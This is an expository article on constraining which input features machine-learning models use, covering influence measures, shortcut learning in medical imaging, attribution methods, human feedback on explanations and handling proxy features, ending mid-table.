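# Constraining which input features a model may rely on

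## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A machine-learning model learns from examples to turn inputs, or features, into predictions. Ordinary training doesn't limit which features the model uses, but the people responsible for the model often want a limit. A lender may have to keep an applicant's age out of its credit decisions. A hospital wants an X-ray model's predictions to depend on the lungs and not on the tag in the corner of the film. Researchers have built methods for restricting the influence of chosen features in tables, images and text. All of these methods need some account of what it means for a model to use a feature, and accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does.

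*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an imagined population in which young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. It compares three predictors of who should get a loan: one uses only income, another uses only age, and the third uses a weighted sum of both. The three agree on nearly every applicant from this population, so a supervisor who checked only their answers would have no reason to prefer any of them. But Sen and colleagues note that US law may excuse a lender that relies on income, even if one age group gets more loans as a result, while it may not excuse direct use of age or of a stand-in such as zip code.

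In this example, age is the restricted feature, whose influence the supervisor wants to limit or remove. Income is a core feature, which the supervisor considers a proper basis for the decision. A permitted zip code is a proxy if it reveals something about the applicant's age. These labels depend on a judgement about the task, so they can't be determined from loan data alone, however much is available.

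### Influence and statistical dependence

A predictor is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a prediction $h(x)$. Training usually looks for the function with the lowest risk, which is the average loss over the population:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(h(X), Y)\,\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong one. For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, which makes the risk equal to the error rate. Data on the whole population isn't available, so the training algorithm minimises the average penalty over a sample. Both averages cover only the kinds of applicant who actually appear, so two predictors that give those applicants the same answers have the same risk, even if they would give other applicants different answers.

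The influence of a feature is how much the prediction changes when that feature changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Statistical dependence is an association between the predictions and the feature in the data, and it can exist without influence. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, illustrate the difference with the example of a moving company that screens job applicants by computer. Men can lift more on average in this example, so hiring is associated with gender whether the system uses gender or lifting ability. The system accepts 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, the rate stays the same, so gender has no influence on the decisions even though they depend on it statistically. When she does the same with lifting ability, the system accepts more women.

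Sen and colleagues measure influence with one member of the family that Datta and colleagues introduced, the average unary quantitative input influence, or auQII. For a feature $f$ and a predictor $h$ it is

$$\iota_f(h) = P\big(h(X) \neq h(X_{-f}\,U_f)\big)$$

$X$ is a randomly chosen applicant and $X_{-f}$ is everything in that applicant's file except $f$. $U_f$ is a fresh value of $f$ drawn from its marginal distribution, which is its distribution across the whole population regardless of the rest of the file. The formula gives the chance that the decision changes when $f$ is redrawn. An analyst can approximate it for age by shuffling the age column among the applicants and counting how many decisions change.

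A two-valued version of the credit example, with invented numbers, shows the calculation. Let half the applicants be old and half young, let half have high incomes and half low, and let age and income agree (old with high, young with low) in 95% of cases. That leaves 2.5% who are old with a low income and 2.5% who are young with a high one. Suppose that old applicants with high incomes always repay, that young applicants with low incomes never do, and that repayment in the remaining 5% is a coin toss. Four rules fit the predictable applicants perfectly:

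| Approve if the applicant | Old, low income | Young, high income | Influence of age | Influence of income | Approval rate, old / young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a high income | deny | approve | 0 | 0.5 | 95% / 5% |
| is old | approve | deny | 0.5 | 0 | 100% / 0% |
| is old and has a high income | deny | deny | 0.25 | 0.25 | 95% / 0% |
| is old or has a high income | approve | approve | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% / 5% |

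Redrawing age never changes the income rule's decision, so the influence of age under that rule is 0. Under the age rule, the decision flips whenever the new age differs from the old one, which happens half the time, so the influence is 0.5. Under the rule that requires both, the decision flips only if the applicant has a high income (probability 0.5) and the new age differs from the old one (also 0.5), so the influence is 0.25.

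The income rule and the age rule disagree on 5% of applicants and are at opposite ends of the scale for the influence of age. But all four rules have an error rate of 2.5%, the lowest possible, so risk minimisation gives no basis for choosing among them.

Approval rates are almost as unhelpful. The gap between old and young is 90 percentage points under a rule that ignores age and 100 under a rule that uses only age. A supervisor could demand equal rates for the two groups, but that would also forbid the income rule and reduce accuracy.

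The size of the measure depends on the population as well as the predictor, which matters when using it to set a limit. If 90% of applicants were old, a redrawn age would differ from the original only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the influence of age in the age rule would fall from 0.5 to 0.18 without any change to the rule. Only an influence of zero is unaffected by such a shift in the population, as long as both ages still occur.

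Redrawing one feature at a time can also miss reliance on several features that carry the same information. Suppose a file records the applicant's age band in three columns, and a predictor follows the majority. Redrawing any one column changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority, so each column has influence 0 even though the predictor uses only age. Datta and colleagues therefore also define the influence of a set of inputs, which is found by redrawing the whole set together. The set of three columns would have influence 0.5.

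### How much freedom accuracy leaves

The four rules are a special case of Theorem 1 in Sen and colleagues. Let $\varphi$ be any condition on an applicant's file that real applicants meet with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose that, with probability $\gamma$, a real applicant does not meet $\varphi$ but would after a redraw of feature $f$. Then for any predictor $h$, there is a predictor that differs from $h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of real applicants and in which the influence of $f$ is at least $\gamma/2$. There is also a predictor that differs from $h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of real applicants and in which the influence of $f$ is at most $1 - \gamma/2$.

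In the credit example, the useful condition is "age and income disagree". It holds for 5% of real applicants, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Redrawing age changes it half the time, and each of the other 95% would meet the condition if their age changed, so $\gamma = 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$ and $\gamma/2 = 0.2375$. Whatever predictor the lender starts with, even the income rule, some predictor that matches it on at least 95% of applicants gives age an influence of 0.2375 or more.

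The proof averages over a family of predictors. Each predictor keeps the answers of $h$ where $\varphi$ fails and replaces them where $\varphi$ holds with coin tosses, fixed once for each possible file, so it differs from $h$ on at most $\varepsilon$ of the population. Redrawing $f$ moves the applicant from outside $\varphi$ to inside it with probability $\gamma$. In that case the old answer is fixed and the new one is a coin toss, so the two differ half the time. The influence averaged over all possible tosses is therefore at least $\gamma/2$, and some predictor in the family has at least that much influence. Even if every other redraw flipped the decision, the average could not exceed $1 - \gamma/2$, so some predictor has at most that much influence. The table above lists the whole family for the income rule, since there are two rare kinds of applicant and two possible answers for each.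 The average influence of age across its four rows is 0.25, just above the guaranteed 0.2375.

The theorem's upper bound of 0.7625 is uninformative here. Age takes two values equally often, so the redrawn age matches the original half the time, and no predictor could give age an influence above 0.5. More importantly, the theorem does not guarantee that an accurate predictor with zero influence exists. One exists in this example because income alone is enough to predict repayment. Suppose we added a middle-aged group whose incomes are as low as those of the young but who usually repay. The theorem would still apply, because rare combinations of age and income would still exist. But any predictor that ignored age would have to treat the young and the middle-aged with low incomes alike, and it would be wrong about one of the two groups. A supervisor who wanted the model not to use age would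 have to accept those errors or find another feature that distinguishes the groups.

The theorem establishes that a good score on ordinary data is no evidence about a feature's influence when redrawing the feature creates combinations that the data rarely contain. Sen and colleagues also prove that agreement on both the real and the redrawn cases constrains influence, and their training method builds on that result.

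### Shortcuts

In credit, age might go on predicting repayment for as long as the lender is in business, and the objection to using it is legal or moral. Often the objection is more practical: the feature predicts the label in the training data but will stop doing so where the model is used. Such a feature is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the shapes changed places, which showed that it had learned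 location. As in the credit example, more than one rule fit the training data. At least three would have worked (shape, location, or a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures from the same source could have told them apart.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.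 The network reached 0.931 on that set but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. It also scored lower within each of its own two sources, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the pooled score seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart.

Different patients or labelling habits might explain a drop at a new hospital, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They drew training cohorts of 10,000 patients from each source, kept overall prevalence at 5%, and varied only the split of cases between the two. When prevalence was 5% at each site, the network scored 0.739 on internal tests and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana set held only 39 positive cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap between the scores for the unbalanced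 cohort is far too large for that to explain. The network relied more on the hospital when the hospital was more informative about the label.

In this study, Zech and colleagues trained one network to diagnose pneumonia and another to name the hospital an image came from. The heatmaps that highlight a metal token, which technicians place beside the patient, came from the hospital network, though people often retell the study as if the pneumonia network had relied on the token. The hospital network was right on more than 99.9% of images from the two main sources, and most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. These results show that information about the hospital was available all over the image, but not that the pneumonia network used the token. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) likewise treats the presence of a feature in a model's embedding (its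 internal summary of the input) as a precondition for shortcut learning but not proof of it.

The caution applies to much newer models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports a benchmark of 20 large pretrained models for pathology slides, several of which grouped images more by the medical centre they came from than by the biology in them. A diagnostic system built on one of those models could clearly use the medical centre as a shortcut, but the grouping alone does not show whether it does.

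An intervention can show whether a model relies on a feature. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) took networks trained to detect COVID-19 and swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, the other style lowered them, and both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. This is influence in the sense defined above, because the swap changed the markers and left the lungs unchanged. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data may miss such reliance. Their networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model that uses such cues might still score well there for the wrong reasons.

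### Attributions and the input gradient

Redrawing a feature or editing an image takes many runs of the model, and editing also requires knowing in advance what to change. Attribution is a substitute that takes less computation. It gives each input feature a score that estimates the feature's contribution to one prediction. In the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), an attribution method takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns $d$ scores.

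The simplest such score is the input gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_j$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $j$ changes slightly while the others stay fixed. For an image, it gives one number per pixel and colour channel. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes it as a vector perpendicular to the model's decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches from one class to another. Large entries mark the features that would affect the prediction if they changed. The gradient is much faster to compute than scores that require perturbing the input repeatedly, which makes it practical to use inside a training loop.

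The input gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which is its weakness. Suppose a smooth version of the age rule codes young as $a = 0$ and old as $a = 1$, and approves an applicant with probability $\sigma(10(a - 0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. An old applicant's probability of approval is 0.993. The gradient there is only about 0.07, but changing the applicant to young drops the probability to 0.007. Most of this change occurs around $a = 0.5$, where the gradient reaches 2.5 but there are no applicants. The effect of a whole change in a feature is the sum of the gradients along the way, so the gradient at one end can be a poor guide to it. Ross and colleagues accept that input gradients can be uninformatively small far from the boundary, but argue that they are still the right quantity for someone who wants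 to move the boundary.

Other attribution methods compare the prediction with what the model would return without a feature's value, and the distinction between influence and dependence applies to them too. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies Shapley values, which average how far a feature shifts the expected prediction over every order in which the features could become known. Calculating the expected prediction requires filling in values for the unknown features. An interventional version draws these values without regard to the known ones, much as auQII does, while an observational version uses values typical of people who share the known ones.

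Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, with age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement as inputs, but not body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero, but its observational score was not, because it correlates with features the model uses. On a second dataset, of personal loans, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional scores than by observational ones.

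That favours the interventional version for finding out what a model uses, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. They find the observational version better for questions about the world the data describe, such as which genes drive a response to a drug, and say it can help expose a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates. They also note an existing objection that redrawing tests the model on impossible cases, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment. The objection has some force when the number is meant to describe decisions about real people, but less when the supervisor worries that the correlations will change, since cases that were rare in training may then be common.

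Every attribution method requires choices of this kind, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and rates attributions as useful for triage and debugging. According to Sarpong and Commey, an adversary can also produce almost any attribution map with a negligible change to the prediction, so a supervisor who sees the score for age fall to zero still has to change some ages and check whether the decisions change.

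## Stating the restriction: what the supervisor marks, and at what cost

An applicant's age has its own column in a lender's data, so a supervisor can name that column once and the restriction covers every applicant. She can't do this for a hospital tag on an X-ray, because the tag may be in a different corner of each film, and on films without a tag the same pixels show ordinary anatomy. She needs another way to identify the tag for the training algorithm, and her choice affects which methods she can use and how much work she has to do.

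### Forms of restriction

| The supervisor supplies | Example | What it leaves out | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of features for all examples | Never use age | Features with no fixed column or position; proxies that aren't on the list | Dropping the feature, averaging over its values, limiting its measured influence |
| A mask for each example | Ignore this corner of this X-ray | Features with no location, or in the same place as core features | Penalties on attributions; training on altered versions of the marked region |
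| A permitted direction of effect | A higher income must never lower the chance of approval | How large the effect may be | Models with built-in limits on the shape of each effect |
| Pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction | Changing the name on this CV must not matter | Changes that nobody can make realistically | Adding the altered inputs to the training data; penalising differences within pairs |
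| Group labels | This patient has pneumonia and comes from hospital A | Where the feature is in the input; combinations with no examples | Reweighting or rebalancing the groups |
| A named concept, with examples that do and don't contain it | Watermark | Concepts that the network doesn't represent separately | Removing or penalising a direction in the network's internal representation |

A list can work for text as well as tables if each word counts as a feature. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* describes EluciDebug, a prototype email sorter that shows users which words separate their work emails from their personal ones and lets them adjust each word's weight.

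For images, the restriction is usually stated as a mask. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, define the training set as triples $(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}, m^{(i)})$ of an input, its label and a mask with one entry per input position, where a non-zero entry marks a position that should not matter. In their skin-lesion data, for example, the masks cover a patch that tends to appear in non-cancerous images. A mask doesn't help when the restricted feature is spread across the whole image. For example, tissue slides from different hospitals can differ in overall colour, and a mask that covered the colour would also cover the cells. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, warn that their method for finding features to mask may miss non-spatial signals such as gender or race.

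Group labels avoid this problem because they record only whether a feature is present. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, label each image with a pair $(t_i, q_i)$, where $t_i$ is the class and $q_i$ is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not. But group methods learn from examples in which the shortcut and the class disagree, and a strong shortcut makes those rare. Delzer and Bender worked mostly with sets of 1,000 images, and in half of those sets the shortcut matched the class 98% of the time. That left each rare group with eight training images and two validation images, so a method that retrains the last layer on equal numbers from all four groups had 32 images to train on.

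Restricting a concept requires similar labels, but only for a representative subset of the data. The analyst finds the direction in the network's internal activations that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Delzer and Bender take both sets of examples from a single class so that the direction doesn't mix the shortcut with the class itself.

Pairs are the most flexible form if someone can make them. They can reveal a shortcut the supervisor hadn't thought of. In one method that Delzer and Bender test, a generative model alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a person or a trusted model judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the two images should have received the same prediction.

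### Finding out what to restrict

Most of these forms require the supervisor to know what to restrict. If she doesn't, she might naturally try to find out from the model's attributions. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works. Its motivating example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

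To build models with known faults, they planted a signal (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To confirm the fault, they took images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the signal. They classified a model as relying on the signal if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

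On images that contained the signal, attribution maps picked out the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. But the engineer in the example has no reason to look at those images in particular. On images without the signal, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the faulty models from normal ones. Attribution maps were also prone to indicating reliance on a signal that the model did not use.

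Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. No type of explanation helped unwarned participants detect the problem. Among those warned, only a concept-based method helped, and only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals, and proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods on this task.

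Reading maps one at a time also makes it easy to miss a shortcut that only some images contain. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis for this problem in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). It sorts the attribution maps of a whole dataset into clusters, so that a person can judge each cluster instead of each map. The analyst computes a map $h_i$ for every example, usually shrinks the maps, and gives each pair a similarity such as

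$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. She sets the similarity to 0 for maps that are not near neighbours. If $S$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, she then finds the eigenvectors of $L = I - D^{-1}S$ with the smallest eigenvalues, and uses each map's entries in those eigenvectors as its new coordinates.

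Suppose the maps form two connected sets, with no similarity between one set and the other. $L$ then has two eigenvalues of 0, and their eigenvectors are constant within each set, so every map in a set lands on the same point. With real data, the maps in a set land only near each other, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate the sets. A large gap between consecutive eigenvalues suggests how many clusters there are.

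Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a model that relied on a copyright tag more than on the horses in the pictures. This method suits that case well because the tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse images, which was enough to form a cluster and left enough untagged images for contrast. A shortcut that appeared in every image of a class would not split the maps into clusters. One that overlapped with the object might not show up in the maps, although Delzer and Bender note that maps from deeper layers of the network can help with overlap. Delzer and Bender knew what the shortcuts in their data were and still needed extensive tuning to get acceptable clusters on some datasets. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. The method worked poorly with very small groups and with complex features such as a person's gender.

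The supervisor could instead compare the model's error rates between groups. This works well if she has guessed the right groups. Delzer and Bender trained a network to tell dark squares from bright ones in images where background brightness predicted the class 98% of the time. On a balanced test set, its accuracy on the worst-scoring group was close to zero. The validation set was little help in detecting this. A model that used only the background would classify 98% of it correctly, and each rare group had two images, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

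Software can search a model's errors for patterns without a guess from the supervisor, but Singla and Feizi point out that this search finds nothing when the shortcut leads to right answers. A standard network they tested classified 95.4% of drake images correctly. Adding noise to surroundings such as water cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding the same noise to parts of the bird cut it by at most 4.6. The model relied heavily on the background, yet it made few errors to analyse in this class.

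### Correcting the model's explanations

Explanatory interactive learning combines finding the features to restrict with marking them. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop of two steps. In a debugging session, the system selects some examples and shows a user its prediction for each, with an explanation such as a heatmap. The user marks any features the model is using improperly. In the update step, an algorithm uses these corrections to retrain the model, and the next session begins with the new version.

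The choice of examples matters if the aim is to find shortcuts. Pesenti and colleagues note that systems usually select the examples whose predictions are most uncertain. But a model may be most confident when a shortcut is present, so this rule could miss the examples the user most needs to see. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) instead selects the training images with the most confident predictions, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features. EluciDebug leaves the choice to the user.

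The loop also depends on the quality of the corrections, which many experiments don't test because they simulate the user. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), an early paper on the loop, tested its CAIPI algorithm with simulated annotators and asked 17 students only about their trust in the system. Later studies with real users raised the concern that the order of examples might bias users. In one, people who saw errors early underestimated the system, while people who saw correct outputs early relied on it too much.

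Pesenti and colleagues tested for such effects with a fictitious face detector. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box around the region that had supposedly led the model to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. Accuracy was the share of the true face box that the participant's final box covered.

In the first experiment, 359 participants judged 40 images each, and the model's box was correct on 60% of them. For one group, the model improved from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second. For another, it declined from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The participants' accuracy was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. Order had its clearest effect on difficult images with a wrong box, where participants who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the model slightly less. Their boxes had an overlap of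 0.19 with the model's, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups. Trust ratings did not differ.

The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images, with a pretend update in between. The model was correct on 40%, 60% or 80% of images in the first session, depending on the group, and on 60% in the second session for all three groups. Participants' accuracy in the second session was 0.78 in each group, and their agreement with the model did not differ significantly between groups.

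Reassuringly, order mattered far less than difficulty. Accuracy in the first experiment was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones. But participants knew what a face looks like and were told that the box should enclose it. A radiologist correcting a heatmap has to decide both what should matter and where it is. Giving feedback may also affect what users think of the model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports a negative effect in object detection, where users correct plain errors. It contrasts this with studies in which users trusted a model more when they adjusted it to their own view of a more subjective task.

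### "Ignore this" and "look here"

A user who sees a bad heatmap can mark what the model should ignore or what it should look at. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared the two on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after adding a bright 4×4 square to a corner of each picture. The corner was random in one version of the data and fixed for each class in the other. Networks were trained on 60,000 pictures with no feedback, with masks of the clothing ("look here") or with masks of the squares ("ignore this"). An extra loss term compared the masks with the network's heatmaps.

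They scored the heatmaps by Dice overlap, which is twice the area that two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. Each cell gives the result for random corners first and for corners fixed by class second:

| Feedback | Overlap with clothing | Overlap with square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 87.65% / 88.00% |
| "Look here" | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 85.20% / 84.50% |
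| "Ignore this" | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 85.53% / 86.21% |

"Ignore this" feedback gave better heatmaps and slightly better accuracy than "look here" feedback, and Hagos and colleagues recommend collecting it first. Both kinds lowered the network's accuracy by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points compared with no feedback, a loss that Hagos and colleagues consider acceptable for better heatmaps.

It is unclear whether the networks ever relied on the squares. The pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, so a heatmap covering the whole picture would have an overlap of 0.04 with a 16-pixel square (2 × 16 / (784 + 16)). The network without feedback scored about the same, 0.05 and 0.04. Hagos and colleagues did not report accuracy with the squares moved or removed, so the experiment shows that the explanations changed, but not that the networks used different features. They also used exact masks, which they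 admit is unrealistic for human users.

A stronger argument for "ignore this" comes from the mathematics of the penalty. Heo and colleagues note that many methods penalise only the attribution of irrelevant features because the attribution of relevant ones has no upper bound. Take a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a core feature and $x_2$ is restricted. Its input gradients are the weights. A penalty of $w_2^2$ has its minimum at $w_2 = 0$, where the restricted feature has no influence. A reward of $w_1^2$ for relying on the core feature has no maximum and does not constrain $w_2$.

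A developer could instead reward the core feature's share of the total, $|w_1| / (|w_1| + |w_2|)$. This reaches its maximum of 1 only when $w_2 = 0$, so "look here" becomes an instruction to ignore everything outside the mark. It therefore also covers shortcuts that nobody suspected, as long as they are outside the marked region. But the marks may leave out something the model needs. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, warn that people who draw coarse outlines can miss important parts of an object or even whole objects, and that training directly on such outlines can wrongly exclude useful features. If an "ignore this" mask misses part of a hospital tag, the model can still use that part, but it can also still use all of the lungs.

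### What the marks cost

Drawing a mask for every image by hand is often impractical. Singla and Feizi reduced the work by asking people to judge neurons instead of images. They started from a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because neurons in the last hidden layer of such a network often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they multiplied every neuron's average activation by its weight in predicting that class and kept the five neurons with the highest products.

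This gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs, and five crowd workers judged each one. The workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps, and decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the neurons responded to something other than the main object, and Singla and Feizi called these spurious. For every neuron, they then took the 65 images of the class with the highest activations and used the neuron's activation map for each image as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1.

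The dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images. In a follow-up check of the 160 spurious neurons, there were 152 for which most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same feature on the most and least strongly activating of the 65 images. The two studies took about 6,600 judgements, or one for every eight images, and nobody had to draw an outline.

The masks may not cover a feature completely, and they include only features that this network had learned. Spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons than among the top ones, so there are probably more further down the ranking. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the procedure to 5,000 pairs of a class and a neuron. Workers confirmed 96.48% of the core features but only 86.83% of the spurious ones, which an "ignore this" restriction needs.

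Heo and colleagues point out that automation is easiest when the restricted feature is systematic or easy to recognise. Recent segmentation models have made many more features easy to recognise. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that outlines whatever a short noun phrase describes. A language model can call it with different phrases and discard the bad masks. *MaskWAM* (2026) uses SAM 3 to label robot videos. A language model identifies the relevant objects from the robot's instruction, SAM 3 outlines and tracks them, and a person checks the result. The checkers had nothing to correct in 91% of the videos, and 50 videos took about three minutes. When the instruction was ambiguous, a person had to click on the right object first, which added 5 to 10 seconds per video.

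These masks mark relevant objects, so they are closer to "look here" than to "ignore this". The same tools could outline hospital tags, but only if someone asked for them. An accurate outline is also not necessarily the most useful one for training. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), training with masks from an earlier version of the segmentation model worked better than training without masks, but masks that the system learned for the task worked best.

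Other recent work automates part of the judgement about what should matter. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, a person describes what matters for each class, and a vision-language model turns the description into corrections for individual images. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) goes further, using a vision-language model to classify a changed attribute as relevant to the task or spurious.

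Having a language model mark the spurious features saves the most labour, but it may make the same associations as the model being corrected. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) tried adding instructions such as "Only focus on" the object itself to stop language models from including spurious attributes when they describe a class. The researchers made the final decisions about which attributes were spurious, after looking at five images per class with heatmaps and consulting Wikipedia and ChatGPT.

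## Restricting the model by construction: dropping, averaging out and shaping features

The simplest way to keep a model from using a feature is to leave it out of the inputs. If a credit model never receives an applicant's age, the age column has exactly zero influence on its predictions. Deletion needs no tuning, and no later change in the population can undo it. But it restricts only the column that the supervisor names. If the data include a proxy for that column, a model trained in the ordinary way will use the proxy instead.

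### How a proxy takes over

Suppose the outcome is the sum of two features, $y = x + z$, where $x$ is a core feature and $z$ is restricted. A third feature, $w$, has no effect on $y$ but has a correlation of 0.8 with $z$. All three features have mean 0 and variance 1, and $x$ is independent of the other two. A linear regression that minimizes mean squared error using all three features gives $x$ and $z$ a weight of 1 each and $w$ a weight of 0, with zero error.

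Without $z$, the regression can use $w$ to guess what $z$ would have been. The best linear guess is $0.8w$, so the fitted model becomes

$$\hat{y} = x + 0.8w$$

The remaining error is the part of $z$ that $w$ can't predict, which has variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. A feature that had no effect on the outcome now has almost as much weight as the restricted feature had, and the predictions still correlate at 0.5 with $z$.

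Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give a similar example about loans. Some clerks set interest rates by salary and race. A lender then trains a model on those rates but leaves race out, as the law requires, and the model gives the applicant's zip code a weight proportional to its correlation with race. The result resembles redlining, in which banks refused loans to people from certain areas. Zip codes are the best-known case, but Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, also describes a lender that ignores race but counts the applicant's high school, and an employer's algorithm that ignores sex but penalises paternity leave.

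The supervisor could delete $w$ as well. In this example she would lose nothing she wanted to keep, because $w$ matters only as a stand-in for $z$. But real proxies often carry legitimate information too, which is lost when they are deleted.

### Averaging the feature out

An alternative is to keep the restricted feature during training and remove it afterwards. The developer first fits a model $\hat{h}$ to all the features, so that $z$ gets the credit for its own effect and $w$ gets a weight of 0. To make a prediction, she ignores the person's actual value of $z$, runs the model with values of $z$ from across the whole population, and averages the results:

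$$\hat{y}_{\text{avg}}(x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{Z'}\left[\hat{h}(x, w, Z')\right]$$

$Z'$ follows the marginal distribution of $z$, as in the redraws used to measure influence. The average of $z$ is 0 here, so the prediction is $x$. The proxy has no weight, and the error rises from 0.36 to 1.

How much that increase matters depends on what $y$ records. If $y$ is repayment and $z$ helps to predict it, the lender has lost real accuracy. If $y$ records the decisions of clerks who discriminated, a low error means only that the model imitates them well. Compared with $x$, the decision the clerks should have made, the averaged model has an error of 0 and the model without $z$ has an error of 0.64. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) proves a more general result for outcomes of the form $y = u + h(z)$, where $u$ is the non-discriminatory decision and $h$ is any function of the protected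 trait: a version of the method that also optimises the distribution of $Z'$ minimises the expected loss on $u$.

The idea is older than the machine-learning work on it. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed it for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service, and illustrated it with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers. They argue that it can eliminate proxy effects while preserving accuracy that a ban on contentious variables would lose. Changing the example to $y = x + z + 0.5w$, so that the proxy has a legitimate effect of its own, shows where the advantage comes from:

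| Method | Weight of $w$ | Mean squared error | Correlation of predictions with $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all features | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Delete $z$ | 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Delete $z$ and $w$ | none | 2.05 | 0 |
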